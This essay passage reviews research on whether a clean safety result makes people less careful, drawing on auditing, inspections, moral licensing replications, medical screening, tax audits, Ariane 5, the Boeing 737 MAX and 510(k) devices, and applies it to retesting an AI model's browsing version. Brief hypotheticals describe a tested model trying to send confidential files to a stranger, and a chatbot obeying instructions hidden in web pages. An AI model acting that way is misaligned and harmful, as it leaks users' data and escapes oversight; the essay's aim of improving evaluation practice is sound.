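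*Audit Partner Evaluation of Compensating Controls* (2010) tested 90 audit partners, the most senior people in their firms. They judged a compensating control, which is a check that makes up for a weakness elsewhere, such as a manager's monthly review that would catch errors in a faulty billing system. Partners who also learned of a serious weakness unrelated to this control wanted the control to be more precise and to be tested more. Information about the client's overall level of risk made no difference to the partners' judgments.

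Specific bad news affected the partners' judgments of something unrelated, but general background information did not. This is some evidence against the idea that a good overall impression always makes experts lenient. The partners' question was also narrow and well defined, which may have mattered. A safety team that asks whether a filter will stop instructions hidden in web pages may be less prone to a halo effect than one that asks whether it is comfortable with the browsing version.

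### Last year's answers on this year's form

An old result can also influence a new judgment in a more ordinary way, through paperwork. Audit firms often give their staff forms that already contain last year's risk ratings and the evidence for them. Bonner and Majors (2025), in *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors' Risk Assessment Accuracy*, tested the effect of such forms on 111 audit staff, who averaged a little over a year of experience.

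The auditors read about a client's current situation and rated 19 risk factors from 1 to 5. Eight of the risks had gone up since the previous year, six had gone down and five had stayed the same. Half of the auditors had forms with last year's answers filled in, and the other half had blank forms. Everyone could look up last year's answers in a separate file, so the two groups had the same information. Some auditors also received an instruction, described below. Among those who didn't, the average scores were:

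| | Last year's answers filled in | Blank form |
|---|---|---|
| Changed risks moved in the right direction (of 14) | 7.39 | 9.82 |
| Unchanged risks left alone (of 5) | 4.57 | 3.14 |

The filled-in form made auditors miss more of the changes, as in an earlier experiment, but it also kept them from changing ratings that were still right. If every error counts equally, then by these scores the filled-in form is more accurate overall when fewer than about 62% of the risks have changed. A safety team could therefore reasonably start from the original model's assessment if the new version differs in only a few ways. But the two errors are rarely equally serious, because missing a new danger usually does more harm than rechecking an old one.

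The experiment is evidence of inertia rather than optimism. Its main score combines risks that rose with risks that fell, so auditors who kept last year's ratings were sometimes too pessimistic. For an AI team that starts from a clean result, however, inertia and optimism have much the same effect. If the original form rates every risk as low, the only possible error from leaving it unchanged is to rate a risk too low.

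Bonner and Majors also asked the auditors how acceptable they found it to keep last year's rating when unsure. Among those who found it more acceptable than average, the filled-in form reduced correct changes by about 3.4 out of 14. Among those who found it less acceptable, the reduction was about 1.1, which could be due to chance. The statistical evidence that the form's effect differed between the groups is weak, but the pattern fits the idea that people treat a filled-in answer as one their employer endorses.

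The extra instruction told auditors that the firm wanted them to get the direction of each change right without worrying about the exact number, and explained why direction mattered. With this instruction, auditors using filled-in forms got 9.26 of the 14 changed risks right, compared with 10.11 for those using blank forms. The gap shrank from 2.4 to under one, but the evidence that the instruction narrowed it was only marginal.

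This study is probably the most similar in form to an AI safety team's work. A team assessing the browsing version might copy the original version's risk assessment and edit it. The main difference is that the study's auditors were junior and worked alone online, whereas several people might review a release decision. But reviewers who all use the same filled-in form may miss the same changes.

### Whether one restaurant affects the next

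Laboratory studies may exaggerate or miss what people do in their jobs. In *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel (2017) studied 12,017 food-safety inspections by 86 inspectors in Alaska, one Illinois county and one New Jersey county. They asked whether what an inspector found at one food business affected how many violations the same inspector cited at the next.

Because some inspectors are stricter than others and some restaurants are dirtier, Ibanez and Toffel compared different visits by the same inspector to the same restaurant. They looked at whether the inspector had just come from a good site or a bad one. Inspectors had limited freedom to choose the order of their visits, which depended mostly on due dates and travel time.

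Each additional violation an inspector found at one site raised the number cited at the next by about 1.5%. An inspector who had just left a spotless site would therefore cite about 3% fewer violations than one who had just found two. This effect is small, since inspectors find an average of 2.4 violations per visit. Each additional inspection done earlier the same day also reduced citations by about 3%.

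Bad outcomes affected the next inspection more than good ones did. After visiting a site with at least two more violations than at its previous inspection, inspectors cited 8% more violations at the next site, or about one extra violation for every five inspections. After they visited a site that had improved by at least two violations, there was no detectable change. The later journal version, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, also reports a stronger effect after a decline than after an improvement.

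The bad outcomes probably made the inspections more accurate. An inspector needs evidence to cite a violation, so Ibanez and Toffel assume that inspectors overlook violations but don't make them up. On that assumption, the extra citations after a bad site were for real violations that the inspector would have missed with the usual level of scrutiny.

The comparison can't rule out every other explanation. An inspector in a strict mood for a few days would cite more violations at several sites in a row, even if no site affected the next. The data also don't separate what inspectors believed about the second restaurant from how hard they looked, so licensing effects may have contributed.

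The setting only partly resembles an AI team's. The inspectors were professionals doing consequential work, and they did not know that anyone would study the order of their visits. But the restaurants were mostly separate businesses, more like models from different developers than like a model and its fine-tuned copy. The inspectors also visited the second restaurant, while an AI team with a clean result may decide not to test the second system at all.

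A good result can even make people judge the next case more harshly. Ibanez and Toffel cite research by Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) that found judges, loan reviewers and baseball umpires were more likely to reject a case just after accepting one. One possible reason is that people expect good and bad cases to alternate more than they do. An AI evaluator who has passed three models in a row might similarly feel that the fourth is due to fail.

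### What people infer from a missing mark

People may draw conclusions about an untested thing from its lack of a warning, as well as from good results for other things. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) studied this with news headlines in *The Implied Truth Effect*. Social media companies can attach warnings to false stories, but they can't check every story, so a headline without a warning might be true or might not have been checked.

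In the first study, 5,271 people rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. One group saw no warnings, and the other saw warnings on six of the false headlines. Without warnings, the false headlines had an average rating of 0.220 on a scale from 0 to 1. The warnings lowered the average to 0.187 for the false headlines that had them and raised it slightly, to 0.229, for the false headlines that didn't. With so many participants, even this tiny increase was unlikely to be due to chance.

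The second study used a more obvious label, the word "FALSE" stamped across the picture, and asked 1,568 people whether they would consider sharing each headline. All of them sometimes shared political content. A third group saw "FALSE" on most of the false headlines and "TRUE" on most of the true ones. The share of people willing to pass on an unmarked false headline depended heavily on the labels around it:

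| Labels on other headlines | Would consider sharing an unmarked false headline |
|---|---|
| None | 29.8% |
| "FALSE" only | 36.2% |
| "FALSE" and "TRUE" | 26.9% |

When people saw only "FALSE" labels, 38% said afterwards that unmarked headlines had been checked and verified, even though the instructions had explained that an unmarked headline might be true or unchecked. When people saw labels for both true and false headlines, 16% made that mistake.

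Much of this effect is good reasoning. Each person saw 16 true and 16 false headlines, and 12 of the false ones were marked "FALSE". Of the 20 unmarked headlines that remained, 16, or 80%, were true, whereas someone who saw no labels would be right to expect only 50%. Pennycook and colleagues prove more generally that a person who follows Bayes' rule will trust unmarked headlines more once some of the false ones carry warnings. This extra trust is warranted for the unmarked group as a whole, although it also makes people more likely to believe the four false headlines in it.

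The same arithmetic doesn't explain the last row, where both labels were in use. Four true and four false headlines remained unmarked, so an unmarked headline again had a 50% chance of being true. Yet people were slightly less willing to share unmarked headlines than when there were no labels at all. For true headlines, willingness fell from about 40% to 35%. Seeing some headlines approved seems to have made people wary of the rest, including the true ones. But sharing isn't the same as believing, and people may just have preferred to share headlines that wouldn't embarrass them.

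This suggests that how a developer displays its test results may matter as much as the results. If an internal dashboard marks only systems that failed, a blank entry for the browsing version may look like a pass. If it also marks systems that passed, someone is more likely to ask about the blank entry. However, the social media users were judging dozens of headlines by strangers, whereas an engineer who sees a blank entry can find out what it means.

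Experiments on certification labels for AI are closer in subject but measure something slightly different. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) combined 12 interviews with a survey of 302 members of the public. Labels increased people's trust in AI systems and their willingness to use them, especially where the stakes were high. In the interviews, labels eased worries about privacy more than worries about how well the model worked, so people did not treat them as approval of everything. *In Seal We Trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not affect trust, except among people who trusted the issuer.

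Both studies measured trust in the labeled system. To detect spillover, researchers would also have to show people a related system without a label and compare their opinion of it with that of people who had seen no labels. The headline experiments suggest that people might trust the unlabeled system less if they saw the two side by side, while the halo experiments suggest that they might trust it more if they saw it alone under the same brand name.

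People who rely on such labels may be poorly placed to notice what the labels omit. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) argue for independent certification in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* and criticize most current evaluation for covering a model and its outputs rather than the system in use. They cite a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73% thought companies with better responsible-AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. An investor in the other 86% who sees that a model has passed may have no easy way to tell whether the test included the browsing version.

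## Does a clean result make people less careful afterwards?

An engineer may skim the logs after a clean result and still estimate the risk accurately. The experiments on halo effects and auditors mostly measured judgments, so they could not detect this kind of carelessness. Psychologists who study licensing effects have mostly tested whether people behave worse after a good deed, which they call moral licensing, but many attempts to repeat those experiments have failed. Better evidence comes from studies of people who passed a medical test or a tax audit, and of companies that saw a competitor punished.

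### Credits and credentials

The older of the two main explanations of moral licensing is that good acts earn moral credits. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) traces this idea to work by Nisan in 1990. A good act makes people feel more moral than they need to feel, so they can then do something bad without thinking badly of themselves, even though they still recognize that it is bad.

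The other explanation is that good acts provide credentials, which change how people interpret later acts, so that an act that would otherwise have seemed bad no longer does. A manager who has hired several women, for example, may prefer a man for the next job without suspecting himself of sexism.

Credits should work across different parts of life, so recycling could make someone feel entitled to cheat at cards. Credentials, however, should work only when the two acts are related and the second is open to interpretation. An engineer who gave up three weekends for an evaluation and then feels entitled to skip the log review is relying on credits. A team known for careful testing is relying on credentials if it ships the browsing version untested and everyone sees this as sensible prioritizing. Lapses that rest on credentials are probably harder to catch, because nobody involved thinks there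 has been a lapse.

Monin and Miller (2001), in *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice*, tested the credentials explanation on Princeton students. In one experiment, 132 students chose among five applicants for a consulting job. The clearly best applicant was a white woman or a Black man for some students and a white man for others. The students then considered a second job in a setting hostile to women or Black people, such as a police force whose officers told racist jokes, and rated whether the job suited a man, or a white person, better. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant no preference, students whose best applicant had been a woman or a Black man averaged 4.8, and the others averaged 4.4.

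A further experiment tested whether credentials work by impressing other people. Some students gave their second answer to a new experimenter who hadn't seen their first choice. They averaged 4.8, almost the same as the 4.9 among students who kept the same experimenter. Students without credentials averaged 4.2. Monin and Miller concluded that credentials work at least partly by affecting people's image of themselves, but the experiment had only 30 participants across three groups.

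The first choice was very weak evidence that someone was unprejudiced, since the star applicant had the best grades and a degree from a prestigious college. If such weak evidence can license later behavior, passing an easy safety test might be enough to make a team less careful, so it is important to know whether the effect is real.

### How much of the effect survives

Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2015), in *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing*, combined 91 studies and found that people who had done a good deed then behaved worse than people who hadn't, by an average of 0.31 standard deviations (*d* = 0.31). If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had done the good deed would behave worse about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if good deeds made no difference.

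Published studies showed larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggests that journals were favoring positive results. Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, tried to correct for this using 76 independent effects from a later collection of studies. Their uncorrected average was 0.27. They then applied two corrections:

- The first looks at whether small, imprecise studies report larger effects than big ones, as they would if small studies with weak results went unpublished. It extends that trend to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. This gave −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero.
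- The second estimates how likely a study without a statistically significant result is to be published, and adjusts for the studies that are probably missing. This gave 0.18.

Kuper and Bott warn that the first figure may be too low and the second too high.

Direct replications have also found much less licensing than the original experiments did. One large project repeated a Monin and Miller experiment with 3,134 people and found an effect of 0.15, compared with 0.87 in the original. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Licensing via Credentials*, repeated the star-applicant experiment online with 932 Americans. They found almost no effect for race (0.02 to 0.08) and an effect in the opposite direction for gender (−0.38 to −0.50).

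The experiments chosen for these replications might have been unusually fragile. To avoid that problem, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, chose studies at random from the literature and repeated them with samples two and a half times as large. Licensing appeared in 73% of the original findings but in only two of the 25 replication findings, one of them marginal. Five showed the reverse, with good behavior leading to more good behavior, and the other 18 showed no clear effect. The original studies were far too small to reliably detect an effect of the size found in the replications. Half of them had a chance of about 11% or less of detecting it.

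Xiao and colleagues and Donnelly and colleagues both ran their replications online, where people may feel that nobody is watching. Rotella, Jung and colleagues argue in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* that this explains many of the failures to replicate. On their account, people who have shown others that they are good can behave slightly worse and keep their reputation. Across 115 experiments with 21,770 participants, the average licensing effect was 0.65 when others could see what participants did and 0.13 when they couldn't. Correcting for publication bias lowered these estimates to 0.51 and about zero.

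The 0.51 estimate deserves caution because it rests on 11 effects from 546 people, and plausible values range from 0 to 0.79. Rotella and colleagues also compared existing experiments that differed in many ways, rather than randomly assigning people to be watched. Still, their result suggests that a public announcement about safety might make people more careless afterwards than work that nobody outside the team sees.

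The remaining evidence therefore supports an average effect between zero and about 0.2, and possibly a larger one when people are being watched. With an effect of 0.18, someone who had done a good deed would behave worse than someone who hadn't about 55% of the time. A safety manager could easily miss an effect that small in one team, but it might matter across hundreds of decisions.

The type of lapse matters too. Ferguson and colleagues combined 217 effects and found reliable licensing when experiments measured active bad behavior, such as cheating (an average effect of 0.25), but not when they measured whether people did fewer good things. Skimming a log is closer to doing less good than to cheating, so this evidence gives little reason to expect licensing there.

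Good behavior can also lead to more of the same. In experiments, people who first agreed to a small request to help became more likely to agree to a larger one, and this effect, at 0.44, was stronger than licensing. A team that has run one evaluation may therefore be easier to persuade to run another. Mullen and Monin, in *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior* (2016), propose that people tend to stay consistent when they connect a good act to their values, and to slack off when they think concretely about what they have done. If so, telling a team why the evaluation mattered would work better than congratulating it on finishing. But their review predates most of the failed replications, so the differences between results that it explains may be partly noise.

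### Why passing a test differs from doing a good deed

A pass depends on how the model behaves, unlike a good deed, which a person chooses to do. Many of the people who later work on the browsing version may also have had no part in the test. Monin and Miller studied the evidence people give about themselves through their own acts. They left labels given by others to future research, but noted that such labels can have the opposite effect. In an earlier experiment, people became more helpful after someone called them helpful.

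The original model's clean result also makes a flaw in the browsing version less likely, whereas giving to charity on Monday doesn't make drunk driving any safer on Tuesday. Some reduction in care after a pass can therefore be sensible. In the earlier cost example, testing the browsing version was worth the money if the chance of a flaw was above 4%. A team has a good reason to skip the tests if its warranted estimate falls from 5% to 3%, but not if it falls from 10% to 7%. Evidence that people do less after a pass shows a problem only if they cut back by more than the new estimate justifies.

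The timing of the carelessness could help tell the two causes apart. Running a demanding evaluation is a good deed whatever the result, so if a sense of virtue makes the team careless, the team should become less careful once it has done the work, even before the results arrive. If the team is instead responding to what it learned from the result, it should become less careful only after a pass.

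### Reassurance after a medical test

Passing a cancer screening is more like passing a safety evaluation than doing a good deed is, because someone else runs the test, the result is informative but limited, and the person then decides how much care to take. Doctors have worried about a "health certificate effect", in which people who pass a screening see less need to exercise or stop smoking. This would be a spillover, since a clear bowel screening gives almost no information about the lungs.

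Larsen, Grotmol and colleagues (2007), in *Impact of colorectal cancer screening on future lifestyle choices*, looked for this effect in a Norwegian trial that randomly assigned people aged 50 to 55 to bowel screening or no screening. According to a summary by NEJM Clinician, a service for doctors, about 7,100 of the 13,961 participants answered questions about their habits at the start and three years later. Both groups' habits had mostly improved, but the unscreened group's had generally improved more. The screened group therefore improved less than it might have without screening.

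The difference lasted but remained small in a subgroup of about 5,900 people followed for 11 years. In the interview *Bowel Cancer Screening May Have Small Unwanted Lifestyle Effect*, Paula Berstad, the follow-up's first author, called the effect "modest and without clinical importance" for individuals but said it might still affect health across a whole population.

Random assignment makes this stronger evidence of cause and effect than most studies of reassurance. However, the trial compared people offered screening with people not offered it, so its averages include people whose screening found something. Knudsen, Hjartåker and colleagues (2016) note in *Differences in health behavior at 1-year follow-up* that about nine in ten people screened for bowel cancer get a negative result. Clean results therefore probably dominate the average, but the trial can't show that they caused the difference.

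Reassurance may do more harm when a new warning sign appears. *Over-reassurance and undersupport after a 'false alarm'* (2015) reviewed studies of people who received an all-clear after symptoms that might have been cancer. Some later delayed seeking help for new or returning symptoms, and many attributed the new symptoms to the earlier harmless diagnosis. Some women felt falsely secure for years after a benign breast diagnosis, although women with a benign biopsy can have two to three times the usual risk of later breast cancer. An engineer might similarly dismiss strange behavior in the browsing version as a harmless quirk that somebody investigated in the original.

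The review also found that some patients delayed going back to the doctor because they had felt unsupported after their false alarm, not because they felt reassured. An engineer whose first warning turned out to be nothing may likewise hesitate to raise a second, even if still worried. Telling the team that a clean result has limits would not remove that hesitation.

This evidence is weaker than the Norwegian trial's. Most of the studies used interviews, and *Unintended consequences of an 'all-clear' diagnosis for potential cancer symptoms* (2016) points out that much of the earlier research looked back at small groups of patients who turned out to have cancer. Such studies can explain why some people delayed, but they can't show how often an all-clear leads to delay, because they leave out everyone who was reassured and stayed well.

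Routine screening may reassure people less. In the focus groups reported in *Understanding of a negative bowel screening result*, some participants were surprised to learn that a negative result did not guarantee they were free of cancer, but participants generally said they would still see a doctor if symptoms persisted. However, people don't always predict their own behavior well, and a persistent symptom is harder to ignore than an unusual log entry.

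### Tax audits that find nothing

Tax records show how people behave when they can gain money by being careless or dishonest. Beer, Kasper and colleagues (2020), in *Do Audits Deter or Provoke Future Noncompliance?*, studied about 7,500 self-employed taxpayers in the United States. Self-employed people can hide income more easily than employees can, because employers report their employees' wages to the tax authority.

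The effect of an audit depended heavily on its result. Taxpayers who had to pay extra tax after an audit reported about 64% more taxable income the following year than they would have without the audit. Those who owed no extra tax reported about 15% less.

The 15% fall is much larger than most surviving estimates of moral licensing would suggest, and it has other explanations. A taxpayer who hid income and passed has learned that auditors can miss it. Someone who passed may also think another audit unlikely for a few years. An honest taxpayer who had been cautious may have learned that the auditor accepts more deductions than expected, and can then legally report less income. The study measured reported income, so it can't show how much of the fall came from cheating.

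An AI team could respond for similar reasons. If the original model passes despite a weakness the team knows about, the team learns that the evaluators can miss that weakness. It may then take less care to fix it in the browsing version, even though its own estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

The gains from audits still outweigh the losses if more than about 19% of them find something, assuming the two groups of taxpayers would otherwise have reported similar incomes. In a safety program where few evaluations end in failure, the losses could outweigh the gains.

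### Near misses that look like successes

People can also become less careful after a result that should have worried them. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) studied near misses, in which only luck prevents a disaster. In one experiment, people judged the manager of a fictional space mission that succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by chance. The manager made the same decisions in every version, and people judged the manager much the same whether the mission succeeded or escaped failure by chance.

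In another experiment, participants controlled a rover on Mars and decided whether to drive it through bad weather that might damage it. Those who heard that the rover had come through similar conditions unharmed were more willing to take the risk. Dillon and Tinsley attribute this to people feeling less threatened by a given probability of damage, rather than to a lower estimate of that probability. If they are right, asking a team to estimate a risk may not reveal that the team has become more willing to take it.

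A safety evaluation can record a near miss as a pass. Suppose a model in a test tries to send confidential files to a stranger but fails because a password has expired. If the evaluators score only whether files left the system, the model passes. The team might then feel safer about a version of the model that can browse the web and has working passwords. If they read the transcript, they would raise their estimate of the risk.

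The experiments used invented missions, so they are better evidence that people mistake luck for safety than of how much this mistake changes real decisions.

### When one company's fine makes others careful

A check can also improve the behavior of people who weren't checked. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied water pollution by American pulp and paper mills. In the year after one additional fine, the rate of violations across the state fell by about two-thirds. For example, if 6% of discharge reports had shown violations before the fine, about 2% would afterwards.

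Almost all of this improvement came from the fine's effect on the regulator's reputation. When one mill paid a fine, others in the same state concluded that the regulator was serious and cleaned up too, so a study of only the fined mill would have missed most of the benefit. Shimshack and Ward detected no such effect from non-monetary penalties, such as warning letters.

The fined mills had broken the rules, so this is evidence about what happens after a bad result that leads to a fine. A clean inspection doesn't give other mills the same reason to worry, and might even suggest that the inspector is easy to satisfy. One mill's fine was also relevant to the others because they had the same regulator. Product teams inside an AI company are in a similar position only if the same people can delay or block all their releases.

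### Naming companies in face-analysis audits

Two audits provide an early example from the AI industry. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three companies' commercial products that guessed a person's gender from a photograph, and publicly named the companies. The products made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested those products on the same photographs and also tested products from two companies that the first audit had not covered.

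| Company | Named in the first audit | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate, second audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three named companies had released much-improved versions within seven months. Amazon and Kairos had seen the criticism of their competitors, yet their products made about as many mistakes as the named companies' had in the first audit. This fits the idea that public criticism mainly affects the companies it names, unlike the fines on paper mills.

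The comparison is inconclusive because the first audit didn't measure Amazon's and Kairos's products. They may have improved from an even worse starting point, or not at all. The named companies also knew what kind of photographs the auditors used, so they could have tuned their products to that test. Because the second audit measured only gender guesses, it doesn't show whether those companies took more care over their other products. The audits tested accuracy and bias in much simpler systems than today's models, and they show how companies responded to a bad result, not a clean one.

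### What favors slackening and what favors care

The taxpayers who passed had an incentive to report less income, since doing so saved them money and another audit seemed unlikely. A team that has just passed an evaluation has a similar incentive to be less careful if nobody plans to test the browsing version and shortcuts would help the team meet a deadline. Moral licensing could add to the effect, but these incentives are enough to explain it.

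The paper mills became more careful because a violation had cost a similar company money and they could be next. Without that threat, being watched may not be enough to make people careful. In the experiments Rotella and colleagues reviewed, people slackened more when others could see them, perhaps because a minor lapse would not have spoiled a good reputation. A team that publishes a clean result for its main model might similarly feel that a hurried release would do its reputation little harm. It has less reason to hurry if it knows before the first test that the browsing version will be evaluated separately and that a failure would delay the launch.

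## What happens when approval passes from one product version to the next?

Engineers and regulators in older industries have long counted an earlier version's approval toward a later one. The cases below involve a rocket, an airliner and thousands of medical devices, so they are not evidence about AI developers. But they help distinguish three reasons a later version might not be properly checked: people were overconfident, a rule let them skip the check, or the check would have cost them money.

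### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight on June 4, 1996. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the inquiry board's report, traced the explosion to software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

The software ran in a unit that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. One part of the software aligned the unit before liftoff. On earlier Ariane rockets, this part kept running for about 40 seconds after liftoff, so that engineers could restart an interrupted countdown without waiting 45 minutes for a new alignment. They used that feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need it, but the engineers kept it "for commonality reasons." The board presumed they had not wanted to change software that worked.

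Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 37 seconds into the flight sequence, a number related to that speed became too large for the space the software had reserved for it. The navigation unit shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup unit ran identical software and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. The main computer then processed diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened.

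Engineers had found seven variables that could cause this kind of error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of the variable that later failed, as long as the rocket followed Ariane 4's flight path, so another hundred successful Ariane 4 flights would have revealed almost nothing about the fault.

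The project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. Engineers had planned to include the real unit in ground simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 they decided to use a simulated one instead, partly because they considered the unit fully qualified and partly for practical reasons, such as the difficulty of producing precise test signals. The board accepted all of these reasons as technically valid, but it saw a definite risk in assuming that earlier use had validated the unit. Simulations with the real flight path later reproduced the failure, and *Ariane 501* (1996), a statement from the European Space Agency, included such simulations among the corrective measures.

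Overconfidence explains this case best. Lions and the board criticized the view that software is correct until someone shows it to be at fault. The rules also contributed, because they didn't require system tests to include every real component. The board reported no commercial pressure, but it had little reason to look for any because its task was to find technical causes.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

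Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed shortly after takeoff in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the MAX in 2017 as a changed version of an aircraft first certified in 1967.

Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer must show that the parts it changed, and any parts those changes affect, meet the safety requirements, but it doesn't have to reassess the rest. A significant change normally has to meet the latest requirements, though the manufacturer can ask to use older ones where meeting the latest ones would add little to safety or be impractical. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, notes that Boeing listed 201 significant changes from the previous 737. The FAA exempted the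 MAX from parts of its modern standard for alerting pilots to faults.

The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward and higher, which made its nose tend to pitch up in some conditions. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In both crashes, false sensor readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

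The 737 MAX used the same sensor as the previous 737. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the Changed Product Rule. None of the changes affected the sensor, so the rule did not require anyone to re-examine it. But MCAS now relied on the sensor, which made an old fault much more dangerous. Team members recommended that certification also cover "areas affecting a change." Similarly, if a chatbot already tends to obey any instruction it reads, adding a browser could make that tendency more dangerous.

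Boeing also changed MCAS after assessing it. At first, MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Its analysis of combined failures covered only the high-speed version. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated some other certification documents either.

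Even the original analysis was incomplete, because it considered only the worst case for the angle sensors, in which one stopped working and the other gave false readings. Boeing had already classed that case as catastrophic, so it did not revisit the analysis after adding MCAS. But MCAS made a false reading from just one sensor, which had seemed less serious, far more dangerous. A worst-case analysis covers milder failures only if they remain milder in the new system. A single sensor failure was also much more likely than a failure of both. With invented numbers, if each sensor failed independently on one flight in 100,000, both would fail on the same flight only once in 10 billion flights.

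Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond correctly to a malfunction within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabilizer 0.27 degrees a second, or just over one degree in that time. The stabilizer would have reached the original limit after about two seconds, but under the new limit it could keep moving for about nine. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported that in 2012 one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic."

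Some of this looks like sincere overconfidence. Boeing engineers did not see MCAS as new, partly because a military tanker already had a system of that name. But the tanker's version used at least two sensors and moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and pilots could turn it off by pulling back on the stick. In 2015, however, a Boeing employee who did certification work on the FAA's behalf asked whether the failure of a single sensor could cause trouble.

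Boeing also had strong commercial reasons to present the MAX as a familiar aircraft. Airbus had launched a more fuel-efficient competitor, and an industry analyst estimated that new engines for the 737 would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft. Boeing also wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. The minutes of a 2013 meeting record a warning that calling MCAS a new function might mean "greater certification and training impact." The employees at the meeting agreed to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system.

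Boeing replied that it had repeatedly told regulators about MCAS and described it as new, and that FAA staff had seen the expanded version in flight tests. The dispute is therefore partly about how clearly Boeing explained the system, rather than whether it kept it secret.

In this case, the rule, the commercial incentives and the mistaken beliefs all made the same outcome more likely, and the investigations can't show how much each contributed. Better judgment alone might not have changed that outcome. Even if the engineers had understood MCAS perfectly, their company would still have had reasons to play it down, and the rule would still have let them leave the sensor out.

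### The approvals that nobody investigates

These accidents show how an inherited approval can fail but not how often it does. Investigators study crashes, while the many inherited approvals that work out well get little attention. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of the original 737, and Boeing had delivered more than 9,000 737s before launching it. The chair of the Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that airliners worldwide had averaged one fatal crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. Many of those flights were on derivative aircraft.

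Medical devices provide better evidence, because researchers can compare devices that manufacturers later recalled with devices that they did not. Most devices in the United States reach the market through a route called 510(k), which works as follows:

1. The manufacturer chooses a predicate, an earlier device that is legally on the market.
2. It shows that the new device has the same intended use.
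3. It shows that the technology is also the same, or that any differences raise no new kinds of safety question and the new device is just as safe and effective.
4. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) agrees, the manufacturer can sell the new device, which can then serve as a predicate for later ones.

The FDA calls a device that meets this standard "substantially equivalent," according to a definition quoted in the Becker's Hospital Review article *2 studies note potential flaws in FDA device approvals*. The EU's "similarly safe or safer" test for AI models also relies on comparison with an earlier product.

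*How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* describes an analysis of 113 of the most serious recalls from 2005 to 2009, in which 71% involved 510(k) devices. That share alone doesn't show that 510(k) devices are more likely to have problems than other devices, because most devices came through that route. From 2003 to 2007, the FDA cleared about 11,900 lower- and moderate-risk devices through 510(k) and granted only about 170 original approvals through premarket approval, a stricter route for high-risk devices that usually requires clinical trials.

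In *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) examined 28,556 devices that had gone through either 510(k) or premarket approval. They found that 97% of recalled devices had come through 510(k), but devices with premarket approval had 2.7 times the hazard of recall (the rate at which recalls occur over time). Premarket approval is the stricter route and handles the riskiest devices, so this difference doesn't show that inherited approval makes devices safer.

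Serious recalls are also rare. Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, found that 6.2% of 3,194 plastic surgery devices cleared through 510(k) were recalled. Only 0.3% had a Class I recall, the most serious kind, which indicates a high probability of serious harm or death. A device that hasn't been recalled may still be unsafe, because someone has to notice a problem first, but most inherited approvals in this group did not lead to a known failure.

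### When the earlier device was bad

Comparing 510(k) devices with each other is more informative than comparing the two routes. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., 2023) identified 156 devices cleared through 510(k) that had Class I recalls from 2017 to 2021. Kadakia and colleagues could trace the predicates of 127 devices, and 56 of those devices (44%) had relied on a predicate with a Class I recall of its own.

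The 44% figure has the same selection problem as the accident reports, because it covers only devices that failed. So Kadakia and colleagues also compared devices that had recalled predicates with matched controls, and found them 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall (plausible range 3.6 to 11.4). This is fairly strong evidence that a recall of one device predicts recalls of devices cleared by reference to it.

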